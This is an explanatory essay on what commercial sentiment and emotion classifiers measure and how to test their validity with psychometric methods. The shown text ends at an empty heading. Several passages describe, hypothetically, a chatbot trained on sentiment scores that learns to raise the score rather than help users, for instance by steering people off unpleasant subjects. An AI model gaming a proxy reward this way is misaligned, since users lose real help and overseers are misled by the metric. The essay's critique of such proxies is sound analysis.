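# Do commercial sentiment and emotion classifiers measure anything fit to guide behavior?

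## What the classifiers return and how their scores come to steer a system

Sentiment analysis automatically scores text by how positive or negative it is. Emotion recognition scores text, voices or faces for particular emotions, such as anger or fear. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell ready-made services of this kind, as does Hume AI, a smaller company that specialises in emotional expression. A developer sends the service a product review or a few seconds of speech, and it returns numerical scores. These are often summarised so that a retailer, for example, can track what people write about a new product from week to week.

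Scores can also steer a machine. A voice assistant may slow down when a caller sounds annoyed, and a developer may train a chatbot to write whatever gets the most cheerful replies. The score is then a *value proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes or acts on in place of something people care about, such as whether the caller got help. How good the proxy is depends on these steps: a person feels something and expresses part of it, a model turns the expression into a number, and a developer decides what the machine does with the number. An error at any step can affect what the machine does.

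### From labelled examples to a number

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. To build one for sentiment, developers collect examples, such as product reviews, and have people give each a *label* of positive, neutral or negative. Psychologists call the range from unpleasant to pleasant *valence*. Labelling by hand is expensive, so developers often use star ratings instead and count five stars as positive. For voices and faces, raters choose emotion words for each clip or picture, or rate how strongly each word applies. *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use*, Hume AI's current product page, cites more than 260,000 speech recordings and 370,000 facial images, from a collection with over a million human ratings.

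The label records what a rater found in the text or the face. The data contain no record of what the writer or speaker felt unless the developers also ask that person.

Engineers then train a model on the examples. In the standard design the model computes one raw number $z_k$ for each label $k$, and a function called softmax turns the raw numbers into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

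Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for positive, neutral and negative become shares of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average of $-\log p$ over all the examples, where $p$ is the share the model gives to the label a human chose. That average is lowest when the shares match how often people choose each label. If four in five raters call a certain kind of text positive, the ideal positive share is 0.80, whether the text is lukewarm or ecstatic.

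That share is the model's *confidence*, an estimate of how likely the label is to be right. Vendors publish little about how their models work, but the output of Microsoft's service has this form.

### Scores for text: Google and Microsoft

Google's text service returns two numbers, which Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics* defines. The *score* runs from −1 to 1 and gives the overall emotional leaning of a text. The *magnitude* starts at 0, has no upper limit, and gives the total amount of emotion, positive and negative together, so longer texts tend to have larger magnitudes. In Google's example, the Gettysburg Address gets a score of 0.2 and a magnitude of 3.6, which Google interprets as slightly positive and relatively emotional. The magnitude helps distinguish texts with hardly any emotion from texts whose praise and complaint cancel out, since both can score near 0. Google's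 sample values for a mixed text are a score of 0.0 and a magnitude of 4.0.

Neither number identifies an emotion. Google notes that angry and sad texts both score as negative, so a system cannot use the output to decide whether to calm a customer or comfort them.

Google says the service is meant to find the writer's attitude, but its own examples suggest that it measures something looser. The sample text in Google Cloud's *Analyzing Sentiment*, "Enjoy your vacation!", scores 0.8, though a holiday wish is good manners and may reveal nothing about the writer's mood. The opening sentence of the Gettysburg Address, about liberty and equality, also scores 0.8.

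Google Cloud's service can score sentiment towards each person or thing in a text. In another of its examples, a music fan calls Marvin Gaye the best and adds how sad it was when he died. The first mention of the singer scores 0.4 and the second −0.2, and his overall score is their average, 0.1. A human reader would take the sadness as further evidence of the fan's love, yet it lowers his score.

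The score also combines direction with strength. An earlier version, which Google shut down in December 2019, returned polarity and magnitude separately, and the newer score corresponds to their product, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language API v1beta1 Deprecation Notice*. The customer decides which scores count as "clearly positive". Google suggests picking a threshold, such as 0.25, and moving it to 0.15 if the customer's own data support that.

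Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, instead returns three confidence scores for each sentence and each document, for positive, neutral and negative, which add up to 1. Each sentence gets the label with the highest score, but a document's label depends on the labels of its sentences. A document is positive if it has at least one positive sentence and the rest are neutral, negative if it has at least one negative sentence and the rest are neutral, and "mixed" if it has both positive and negative sentences. So a single complaint among nineteen neutral sentences makes the document negative, and a page of praise with one complaint gets the same "mixed" label as a page split evenly between the two.

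Microsoft's *Transparency note for Sentiment Analysis* gives the most candid account of limits of any of these vendors. The note is undated; this description uses the text online in May 2024, and Microsoft's 2026 documentation still refers developers to the note. Microsoft says it trained the model on product and service reviews and that accuracy falls on other material. In its example, the model may not rate "Shafali was a strong leader" as positive, because "strong" has no clearly positive sense in reviews. The model may also be less accurate on dialects that are rare in the reviews, and it may miss sarcasm. Its overall score is a simple aggregate of the sentence scores and doesn't account for which sentence matters most.

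Microsoft's guidance includes two warnings that apply to steering a system by sentiment scores. It cautions that "the confidence score magnitude does not reflect the intensity of the sentiment", and it advises against automatic action without human intervention where the impact is high. For example, it says an employee's bonus should not depend automatically on sentiment scores from customer-service text. It wants a person to look at the source data whenever someone's economic situation, health or safety is at stake.

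It is easy to mistake the confidence for an amount of positivity, partly because an earlier version of Microsoft's feature used the same range for a different quantity. Microsoft's *Sentiment cognitive skill (v2)* describes that version, which returned one number between 0 for negative and 1 for positive, so 0.5 lay halfway between the two. In the current format, a positive confidence of 0.5 means that the model gives the label "positive" even odds. On Microsoft's help site, under the heading *Confidence score clarification*, a developer described a text that came back as 97% negative with a confidence of 0%, and asked whether the confidence was only ever about positivity.

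### Scores for faces and voices: Amazon and Hume

Amazon Rekognition, the image-analysis service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), assigns emotion labels to faces (happy, sad, angry, confused, disgusted, surprised, calm, fear, or unknown), each with a confidence from 0 to 100. *Emotion*, AWS's undated reference page for this output, describes it as a prediction from facial expressions and "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state". The page says customers should not use it as one, since a person pretending to have a sad face may not be sad. By AWS's own description, then, a robot built to keep the "happy" score high would be working to keep people's faces looking happy, whether or not they felt happy.

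Hume's vocabulary is far larger. According to Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API*, as it stood on 1 December 2026, the service scores each window of speech on up to 413 expressions, such as amusement, and 190 vocal qualities, such as monotone. It scores faces on 48 expressions and 27 visible actions, such as a smile. The list is still changing; in October Hume AI counted 414 expressions for speech, and it tells developers to expect new names.

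Hume AI has described every score in the new service as a probability from 0 to 1. Unlike Azure's three confidence scores, these don't have to add up to 1. In an example on Hume's product page, a caller who has been on hold for twenty minutes gets 0.68 for frustration, 0.34 for tiredness and 0.12 for interest, a total of 1.14.

Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, written for an older service that the company closed in June 2026, gives the plainest explanation of what such a score refers to. Hume wrote that a score reflects how likely an average perceiver is to use a given emotion word for an expression, and warned that the outputs are "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". But in the same answer it wrote that higher values indicate more intense facial movements or vocal modulations, that the models learned from ratings of intensity, and that values can fall outside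 the range from 0 to 1, which a likelihood cannot do. Likelihood and intensity will often agree, because people more readily call a belly laugh amused than a twitch of the lips. They differ for a faint but unmistakable smile, where the likelihood is high and the intensity low.

Hume AI's current evidence also concerns how people perceive expressions. The company reports that its system had the best overall result among 11 systems on 32 public audio datasets. It also reports that, on a set of synthetic faces, its scores agreed more closely with experts' intensity ratings than those of any other model it compared. Synthetic faces don't belong to anyone who could feel an emotion, so that comparison can only show how well the scores match what experts see.

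### Reward, trigger and metric

A developer can use a score as a reward in training, as a trigger while the system runs, or as a metric for choosing between versions of the system. The same error causes different problems in each use.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a number, called a *reward*, for each. Training then makes actions with high rewards more likely. A company that runs a support chatbot could send each customer's next message to a sentiment classifier and use the positive confidence as the chatbot's reward. Hume AI suggested something close to this in its FAQ, which describes developers fine-tuning an AI tutor with measures of expression. Hume said these should be measures that predict students' performance and well-being, and the FAQ puts checking scores against known outcomes before using them to improve the product.

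When the score is a trigger or a filter, the system itself doesn't change, and a score above or below some threshold sets off an action. A call centre might pass a caller to a human whenever the frustration score exceeds 0.6. Hume AI lists routing live calls among the uses for its new service, and its product page adds robots that adjust how they interact with people. Microsoft's sentiment analysis works on text, and since October 2025, according to Microsoft's release notes, AI agents have been able to call it as a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside software. A post by Microsoft (2025) gives the example of an assistant that checks the tone around contentious topics in a meeting transcript before it writes the recap.

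A trigger's usefulness depends on whether each case falls on the right side of the threshold. Microsoft explains in its transparency note that a low threshold on the negative confidence score catches more unhappy customers but also flags more people who are not unhappy. This trade-off is worse when the event is rare. In a hypothetical call centre with 10,000 calls, 200 of them from furious callers, a trigger that catches 90% of the furious callers and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce 180 correct transfers and 490 mistaken ones. Almost three in four transfers would be errors, even though the two rates look respectable on their own. That may be tolerable if the system politely hands the caller over to a human, but not if it closes the caller's account.

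As a metric, the score helps people decide which version of a system to keep. In an A/B test, a company gives one version to half its users and another to the rest, then compares the average scores. Hume's FAQ recommends adding measures of expression to every such test, so that a developer can see how much users laugh or sigh in frustration as well as how long they stay. Random errors matter less here because they average out over thousands of users, but errors that favor one version remain. If version B leads users to write in a terse, technical style, and the classifier gives terse text lower scores, B can lose even when it serves its users better.

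Using the score as a reward is more demanding than either of the other uses. The score must rank the system's possible outputs correctly, and the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, because many training methods strengthen an output in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Training also favors anything that raises the score, including methods the developer didn't anticipate, and researchers have studied this effect in experiments.

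### A reward in the wrong order

Here are two invented customer messages with invented outputs in Azure's format. The chatbot gave different answers to two similar requests, and each message is a customer's reply to one of those answers. The developer uses the confidence score for positive sentiment as the reward.

| Customer's message | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
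| "Works fine, thanks." | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | positive | 0.99 |
| "I cried reading this, because nobody had managed to help my son in two years and you did." | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | positive | 0.80 |

Both labels are correct, and the classifier's lower confidence for the grateful parent is reasonable, because in product reviews "cried" and "nobody had managed to help" would mostly appear in complaints. The developer's mistake is to treat 0.99 and 0.80 as amounts of satisfaction. The average reward is 0.895, so the first answer is 0.095 above it and the second is 0.095 below. A training method that compares rewards with their average will make the chatbot more likely to give the answer that worked fine and less likely to give the one the parent was grateful for.

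Simple repairs do not solve the problem. If the developer subtracts the negative confidence from the positive one, the rewards become 0.99 and 0.64, and the gap grows from 0.19 to 0.35. Using the label alone gives both answers the same reward, which removes the wrong preference but does not create the right one. Microsoft recommends that anyone who depends on intensity use a human reviewer, or further process the individual opinion scores or the original text. Human review is sensible for a weekly report but hard to fit into a training run that scores many thousands of messages.

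The classifier's confidence that a text is positive can also barely rise once it nears 1, so a pleasant remark and the best news of someone's life can both score 0.99. A system trained on this score gets little more reward for an excellent result than for a pleasant one.

Other output formats partly avoid this problem. An older text model of Hume's returned a probability for each point on a nine-point scale from most negative to most positive. The sample in Hume AI's *Emotional language* puts 0.30 on point 5, 0.25 on point 6 and smaller amounts on the rest, for a probability-weighted average of 5.65. If a model splits its probability about evenly between 8 and 9, the average is about 8.5, and if it puts all of it on 6, the average is 6, so uncertainty about the exact label need not look like weaker feeling. Google's score is also meant to reflect strength of feeling to some degree. Both formats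 remove one arithmetic error, but whether an 8 from the model goes with more gratitude in the person still has to be tested.

### Products that change under their users

Vendors have retired or plan to retire several of these services. Microsoft will retire sentiment analysis from Azure on 31 March 2029 and advises customers to move existing work, and start all new projects, on the general models in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. It had already ended a customisable version, still in preview, on 10 January 2025. Google Cloud stopped supporting sentiment models that customers had trained on their own data on 15 June 2025. It directs those customers to Gemini, its general-purpose model, although its ready-made sentiment score is still in the documentation. In AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, Amazon closes three features of its text service to new customers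 and suggests language models as a replacement for two of them, topic modeling and event detection. It leaves the other features, including sentiment analysis, unchanged.

Hume fully replaced its service within a year. Customers could start new jobs on the old service's web page until 14 May 2026 and use the service until 14 June. In October the new service was in limited release, with access on request, and by the start of December Hume had removed the limited-release notice from its guide.

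Even a service that stays open can change. Microsoft now lists sentiment analysis among its "legacy capabilities" and supports only the latest version of the model, so developers cannot keep using an older one. It also notes that outputs may differ between versions. This is a nuisance for a monthly chart of customer opinion, but it is more serious for a company comparing this spring's chatbot with last autumn's. A change in the average score may come from the chatbot or from the classifier, and the company cannot tell which from the scores alone. A threshold tuned last year may also let through a different share of cases.

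The usual replacement for a dedicated classifier is an instruction to a general language model, such as "say whether this message is positive, neutral or negative". Microsoft's training page *Understand text analysis in Foundry* describes both general models that take prompts in ordinary language and purpose-built tools that return structured, deterministic results, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Prompting helps with the problem in the table above, because the developer can name the quantity and ask how grateful the customer sounds on a scale from 0 to 10. But the resulting rating is no longer a share that training has fitted to people's labels for that question, and a small change in the prompt's wording can change the number. Microsoft's cautions about product reviews do not describe such a model, so a developer who switches to one has to find out again what its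 numbers track.

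## How to test whether a score measures what its name says

Nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so psychologists infer such attributes from test answers and then gather evidence that the inference is sound. The attribute is called the *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that testers need such evidence whenever no observable outcome fully defines the quality they want to measure.

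An "anger" score for text could stand for how angry the writer felt, how angry most readers would judge the text to be, or the writer's *stance*, meaning opposition to a particular target. The same number can be good evidence of one of these and poor evidence of another. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) therefore treats validity as a property of what people conclude from a score and do with it. Azure's sentiment score, for example, can't be judged valid or invalid until someone states what they take it to mean.

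*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats validation as an argument. The developer states how the score is meant to be interpreted and used, lists the assumptions this depends on, and collects evidence for or against them. The testing profession's *Standards* recommend this approach, according to *Comparison of Two Approaches to Interpretive Use Arguments*. The call centre that transfers callers with a frustration score above 0.6 assumes that another stretch of the same call would have received a similar score, that callers with higher scores are more frustrated, and that a transfer helps frustrated callers. Even excellent evidence for the first two assumptions would not justify the transfers if transferred callers wait another twenty minutes.

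### Coverage and reliability

*Content coverage* concerns whether the labelled examples include the whole construct and little else. Messick thinks every assessment is both too narrow, leaving out part of the construct, and too broad, responding to things outside it. An anger classifier that learned from comments full of swearing may miss a cold, polite letter from a furious customer, and it may flag two friends who swear at each other affectionately. Coverage can't be calculated with a formula, so the developer defines anger, lists the forms it takes in writing, and asks experts whether the examples include enough of each.

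*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements agree. In the classical model, a score $X$ is the sum of a stable part $T$ and a random error $E$, and reliability is the stable part's share of the variance:

$$X = T + E, \qquad r_{XX} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas to computer scientists. One of its examples is a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the scores probably reflected something else.

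Repeating the measurement is less informative for a text classifier, because a fixed model returns the same number for the same sentence every time and so looks perfectly reliable. A better test is to compare the scores for paraphrases of a message, or for several messages that one person wrote about the same event. With a prompted language model, the developer should also reword the prompt.

The human labels need a reliability test too. Raw agreement between annotators is misleading when one label is rare, because two people who almost always choose the common label will agree often by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

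$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 messages as angry and agree on 90 of the 100. Those 90 include only five messages that both marked as angry. Random labelling at these rates would give an agreement of $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, so kappa is $0.08/0.18$, or about 0.44, despite the 90 per cent agreement.

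*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies measurement theory to language models that grade text. It treats random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity. Random errors average out in an A/B test, but systematic errors do not. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with height. The average of many ruler readings approaches a person's true height, but the average of the heights men list on dating sites is too high because men tend to exaggerate.

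### Agreement with the right things

*Convergent validity* is agreement between very different methods of measuring the same construct. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed it on a continuum with reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods. If two sentiment services both learned from annotators' readings of product reviews, their agreement is closer to reliability. An anger score should also agree with something that doesn't depend on readers, such as what writers report feeling. Kleinberg (2020), in *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis*, went further and randomly assigned people to a happy, neutral or sad condition before they wrote.

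Unreliable measures correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. The *attenuation formula* gives the size of the effect:

$$r_{XY} = \rho_{XY}\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}$$

The observed correlation $r_{XY}$ equals the true correlation $\rho_{XY}$ times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a classifier has a reliability of 0.90 and a one-question self-report has 0.60, the highest correlation we can expect is about 0.73. An observed 0.44 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.60. A modest correlation with self-report is therefore partly due to the questionnaire's low reliability, and critics of classifiers should allow for that. But the formula requires the two measures' random errors to be unrelated. If both measures tend to err in the same direction, the observed correlation is already too high and the correction inflates it further.

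Such comparisons need text and questionnaire answers from the same people, so data for them are scarce. Abbasi, Dobolyi and Netemeyer (2020), in *Constructing a Testbed for Psychometric Natural Language Processing*, collected both from about 8,500 respondents on four constructs: trust in doctors, anxiety about visiting them, ability to use health-related numbers, and people's sense of how well they understand health information. They asked for the text immediately after the survey questions so that the questions would prime the written answers. This helps align the two measures but makes them less independent, and a classifier that did well on these answers might do worse on messages people write unprompted.

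*Discriminant validity* is evidence that a score does not merely track a different construct. For text the usual suspect is topic, with style and length close behind. One check is to predict the score $S$ from the unwanted features $Z_k$ alone:

$$S = \alpha + \sum_k \gamma_k Z_k + \varepsilon$$

The relevant figure is $R^2$, the share of the score's variance that these features explain. A high value is a warning but doesn't prove failure, because some constructs really are related. People are angrier about stolen cars than about changes of address, so even a perfect measure of anger would correlate with topic. Jacobs and Wallach therefore want two measures to correlate only as far as their constructs are related.

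A second check is to test the classifier on a different kind of text. *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* (2023) compares emotion classifiers tested on topics included in their training data with the same kind of classifier tested on topics left out of it. Performance was higher on the included topics in every collection of texts, by 9 points at most and by a negligible amount in some collections. The classifiers had evidently learned to recognize topic to some extent as well as emotion, though how much depends on the data.

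In *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026) tested a model on a different genre and population from those it was trained on. They had language models play invented people, fill in mental-health questionnaires and explain each answer. They then trained a simpler model to predict the questionnaire scores from features that included the emotions and word networks in the explanations. Without retraining, its predictions separated invented diaries by high-scoring characters from those by low-scoring ones, with correlations of up to 0.91. On transcripts of real speech from 63 depressed patients and 52 other people, it classified up to 68% correctly, compared with 55% for calling everyone depressed. Some signal carried over to humans, but much less than the results on synthetic text suggested.

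### Outside criteria, groups and consequences

A score should also predict things that the construct affects and that played no part in building the score. If a frustration score measures frustration, it should help predict which customers cancel next month. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, recommend a regression of this form:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta S + \text{controls} + \varepsilon$$

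The test is whether $S$ still predicts the later outcome $Y$ after controlling for factors that include topic, length and style. They also suggest a placebo, an outcome that the construct could not plausibly affect, such as the weather on the day a customer signed up. If the frustration score predicts that too, something is wrong with the data.

*Measurement invariance* means that people or texts equal on the construct get equal scores on average, whatever their group or language. With $S$ for the score, $C$ for the construct and $G$ for the group:

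$$E[S \mid C=c,\, G=g] = E[S \mid C=c] \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and } g$$

Equally frustrated groups should get the same average frustration score, and a stricter version of the test requires the whole distribution of scores to match. The test compares equally frustrated groups because overall averages can differ for good reasons. If customers in one region get worse service, an accurate score should be higher there. Equal overall averages can also hide a failure, when a worse-served group writes more politely. Suppose two groups of callers are equally frustrated, but one averages 0.7 and the other 0.5. Transferring callers who score above 0.6 will mostly help the first group. To detect this, the developer needs a measure of frustration that doesn't come from the classifier. An easier but partial test is to change only the group named in a sentence and compare the scores.

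The consequences of using the score are the most disputed part. Messick counts them within validity, but he separates harm caused by a defect in the measure, as when reading difficulty lowers a pupil's science score, from harm caused by acting on an accurate measurement, which he considers a problem of social policy. Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" then covers two incompatible concerns, and he wants to keep support for a score's meaning separate from support for its use. For a developer, this is mostly a dispute about terminology, since someone has to justify the use on either view. Using a score can also change the measure itself. Jacobs and Wallach report that when school districts used teacher-effectiveness scores to make employment decisions, teachers began teaching to the test.

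### What accuracy against labels leaves open

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of new texts on which the classifier gives the same label as human annotators. High accuracy means the model has learned to reproduce the labels on texts like those it trained on. This is evidence of convergent validity because the annotators were trying to judge the construct, but it is weak evidence because their labels are also measurements and contain errors.

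Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a researcher who checks whether a drawing test detects "compulsive rigidity" by comparing it with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter, so there is no reason to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the truth and the test as an approximation to it.

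The hardest errors to detect are those that the annotators and the model share. If annotators assume that anyone writing about a stolen car is angry, a model that labels all such messages as angry will score well. Li and colleagues give the example of a toxicity classifier that correlates well with human labels because both the people and the model rate African American English as toxic. More test data of the same kind would not reveal the error. Accuracy on the whole test set can also hide a failure in one group, and it doesn't show whether the score predicts what customers do next. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity from performance on held-out data, the standard test in machine learning.

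Accuracy is much stronger evidence that a score is valid when the score is meant to measure readers' judgement, as Hume AI says of its older scores. New ratings from a representative group of readers test such a score fairly directly.

A measure can also become better than the labels it started from. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. They came to trust it over touch because it gave steadier readings and more regular melting points, and physicists eventually developed a theory that explained why. A classifier could in principle become more reliable than its annotators' labels too, but showing this would require evidence beyond its agreement with them.

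### An accurate anger score that tracks the topic

Campbell and Fiske's *multitrait-multimethod matrix* tests convergent and discriminant validity together. It is a table of correlations among several constructs, each measured by several methods. Every score reflects both the construct and the method used to measure it, and the table helps separate the two. In one of their examples, from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The 0.74 is more likely to come from children rating classmates they like as both courteous and honest than from courteous children being honest.

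In an invented example for text, an insurance company collects 1,000 customer messages and asks each writer how angry they felt and how unpleasant the subject was. A classifier scores the same messages for anger and for negativity of topic. Its anger labels match those of human annotators on 90% of messages, so the company considers them accurate. The diagonal shows the reliabilities in parentheses.

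| | Classifier: anger | Classifier: topic | Self-report: anger | Self-report: topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: anger | (0.95) | | | |
| Classifier: topic | 0.80 | (0.95) | | |
| Self-report: anger | 0.45 | 0.36 | (0.80) | |
| Self-report: topic | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske first require that two measures of the same construct clearly correlate. The classifier's anger score correlates at 0.45 with the anger that writers report. A company that stopped there could truthfully announce that its score is related to how customers say they feel.

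The 0.45 correlation must also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither construct nor method. It does not, because the anger score correlates at 0.63 with how unpleasant writers found the subject. Campbell and Fiske noted that published tests often fail this requirement, even though it seems too obvious to state. They also require the correlation to exceed the one between different constructs measured by the same method. It fails this requirement too, because that correlation is 0.80 for the classifier. Their last requirement, that the constructs show the same pattern of relations under every method, can be tested only with at least three constructs.

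Unreliability doesn't explain the result. Correcting for attenuation raises the correlation with reported anger to 0.52 and the one with reported topic to 0.72. Nor does the real link between anger and unpleasant subjects, which correlate at only 0.40 in the writers' own reports. A *partial correlation* shows what is left between two measures once a third is held constant:

$$\frac{0.45 - 0.63 \times 0.40}{\sqrt{(1-0.63^2)(1-0.40^2)}} \approx 0.28$$

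Among messages on equally unpleasant subjects, the anger score accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in how angry people say they were (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

The classifier could reach 90% accuracy while scoring messages largely by subject if the annotators also judged anger that way. A calm message asking the company to close a dead father's policy would then get a high anger score, and a message from an angry customer who has asked four times for a change of address would get a low one. If the company sends high scorers to a team trained to handle angry people, that team will get the bereaved customer instead of the angry one. If the company trains a chatbot to lower the score, the chatbot can succeed by steering people away from unpleasant subjects.

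### How published text measures fare

Researchers seldom test text measures this thoroughly. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from major computational linguistics conferences, published from 2020 to 2025, that proposed measures of social constructs such as political ideology, hate and emotion. They coded each paper yes, partial or no on seven criteria. For example, a yes for discriminant validity required an explicit test that the measure is distinct from factors such as topic or length, and a yes for predictive validity required a real-world outcome from outside the dataset.

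One of the papers introduced GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that annotators labelled with fine-grained emotions. The last column gives its coding.

| Criterion | Yes | Partial | No | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the construct | 10 | 7 | 0 | Partial |
| Face and content validity | 6 | 11 | 0 | Partial |
| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Convergent validity | 1 | 12 | 4 | Partial |
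| Discriminant validity | 0 | 11 | 6 | No |
| Predictive validity | 1 | 3 | 13 | No |
| Handling of confounders | 0 | 14 | 3 | Partial |

GoEmotions gets its "yes" because it reports chance-corrected agreement between raters, including Cohen's kappa. It gets a "partial" for convergent validity because it reports tests on other emotion datasets, but these are mostly collections of labels too. A "no" means that the paper reports no such test, so the labels might well pass one.

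Li and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their coding, which is itself a measurement. They coded only what papers report, and they suggest double-coding by independent raters as a future improvement, so their table lacks the reliability figure that they ask of others. Some ratings could reasonably change between "partial" and "no", but the broad pattern would hold after a good deal of recoding, since none of the 17 papers earned a "yes" for discriminant validity.

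Li and colleagues also ran two of the missing checks on the GoEmotions label "gratitude". They built a simple model to estimate the probability that annotators gave a comment this label, and made eight versions by varying the underlying language model, how it combined words, and whether they removed capitals and punctuation. Across 2,000 comments, the versions agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement). They then tried to predict the gratitude score from unwanted features alone. Length and style explained 2% of its variance, and topic explained 78%.

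That 78% probably overstates the problem. Li and colleagues represented topic by a statistical summary of the words in each comment, including "thanks", which is a large part of the evidence for gratitude and not a nuisance. Topic alone ranked a random comment with the human label above a random one without it 96.6% of the time, and adding the score raised this only to 98.3%. The model's mistakes are perhaps more informative. For example, it counted a sarcastic thank-you, followed by an insult, as gratitude. A fairer discriminant test would use many such comments, in which people use the vocabulary of thanks without feeling grateful.

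*ValiTex* (Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner, 2023) describes three kinds of evidence that social scientists can use to validate a measure. Substantive evidence covers the definition of the construct and the reasons for choosing the data and method, structural evidence covers the properties of the model and its output, and external evidence covers how the output relates to independent information. A checklist marks each validation step as recommended or optional for seven types of method, from word lists to prompted language models. The framework was partly a response to earlier work by Birkenmaier and others, which found that published studies named the kind of evidence for only 9% of their validation steps.

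Birkenmaier and colleagues deliberately provide no checklist for closed commercial services and generally avoid them for scientific measurement, because a vendor can change the model without anyone noticing. This is a strong objection in science, where others must be able to repeat a study. A company can still compare a commercial classifier's scores on its own texts with outside evidence, as long as it repeats the comparison regularly.

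The wider literature on sentiment is no better. In *Sentiment Analysis in Digital Spaces*, Äyräväinen, Hinds and Davidson (2023) examined 38 reviews covering 2,275 studies of online data. They report that such reviews rarely address whether the methods are valid, that researchers share no formal definition of sentiment, and that no "ground truth" exists to check scores against. They also found that the reviews' own methods lacked rigor. Their search ended in January 2023, so it provides little evidence about current language models. But better models would still need a definition of sentiment, because without one it's unclear what they are better at.

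Researchers have begun to compute the matrix for machine judgements. *EviDial* (2026) reports one for yes-or-no judgements, made under five protocols, of whether each of nine depression symptoms could be assessed. Judgements of the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.74 on average, and judgements of different symptoms under the same protocol at 0.31. Campbell and Fiske require the first correlation to be higher. The separation was much clearer in the English-language data (0.55 against 0.05) than in the Chinese (0.84 against 0.51). *EviDial* cautions that these figures do not independently confirm construct validity. If the protocols rely on similar models reading the same conversations, their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

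### When prediction is enough

A developer may reply that a score can be useful even if no one knows what it measures. For example, a bank can use a frustration score to decide which customers to call if those with high scores tend to close their accounts and a phone call persuades them to stay.

Cronbach and Meehl accepted a version of this argument. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher who only wants to predict that sweating needs no evidence beyond the correlation and a description of the study. Asking what the test "really" measures makes sense only once someone says it measures anxiety. Likewise, an employer who doesn't care about blocks can still use a block-moving test if it predicts good work.

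The reply therefore holds when the developer can observe the outcome that matters, checks the score against that outcome in the same kind of people and situations, and keeps checking. The bank meets these conditions if it records which accounts close. It also needs evidence that the phone calls help, which it could get by calling a random half of the high scorers, because a score can accurately predict who will leave without identifying who would be persuaded by a call.

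The argument fails when the outcome is only a proxy. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used predicted future costs as a measure of medical need. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted cost differed in health. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this. A company that wants customers to get help but predicts cheerful replies has the same problem.

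It also fails in new situations. Cronbach and Meehl noted that a counsellor has to forecast behavior in circumstances where nobody has measured the test's correlation, and so must rely on knowledge about anxiety in general. The problem is harder for a system that trains on a score, because the training creates new circumstances. Each round changes what the chatbot writes and therefore what people write back, so a correlation from last month's conversations describes replies to an earlier version of the chatbot.

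## Whether scores match what people feel

A woman who has been on hold for twenty minutes is furious, but she makes a point of being polite to staff, so she only asks, "Could you tell me how much longer this will take?" Raters would judge the sentence calm, and a classifier trained on their ratings would give it a low frustration score, because her words don't express her anger. A man in the same queue does express his anger, saying "Well, that's just wonderful" in a flat voice, but a classifier given only the transcript scores him as delighted.

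A score can therefore lose a feeling at two steps: when the person expresses it, and when an observer, human or machine, labels the expression. In the simplest case the losses multiply. Let $F$ be the feeling, $E$ the expression and $L$ the label. If the relations between them are linear and the observer learns about the feeling only from the expression, then

$$r_{FL} = r_{FE} \times r_{EL}$$

If feelings correlate at 0.5 with expressions, and expressions at 0.8 with labels, then labels correlate at 0.4 with feelings. A classifier that labeled expressions perfectly would raise that only to 0.5. An observer who also knows the situation can do better, since most people find twenty minutes on hold annoying. But part of the score would then reflect the wait, and the rare caller who doesn't mind waiting would get the same score as everyone else.

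### Four things a score might track

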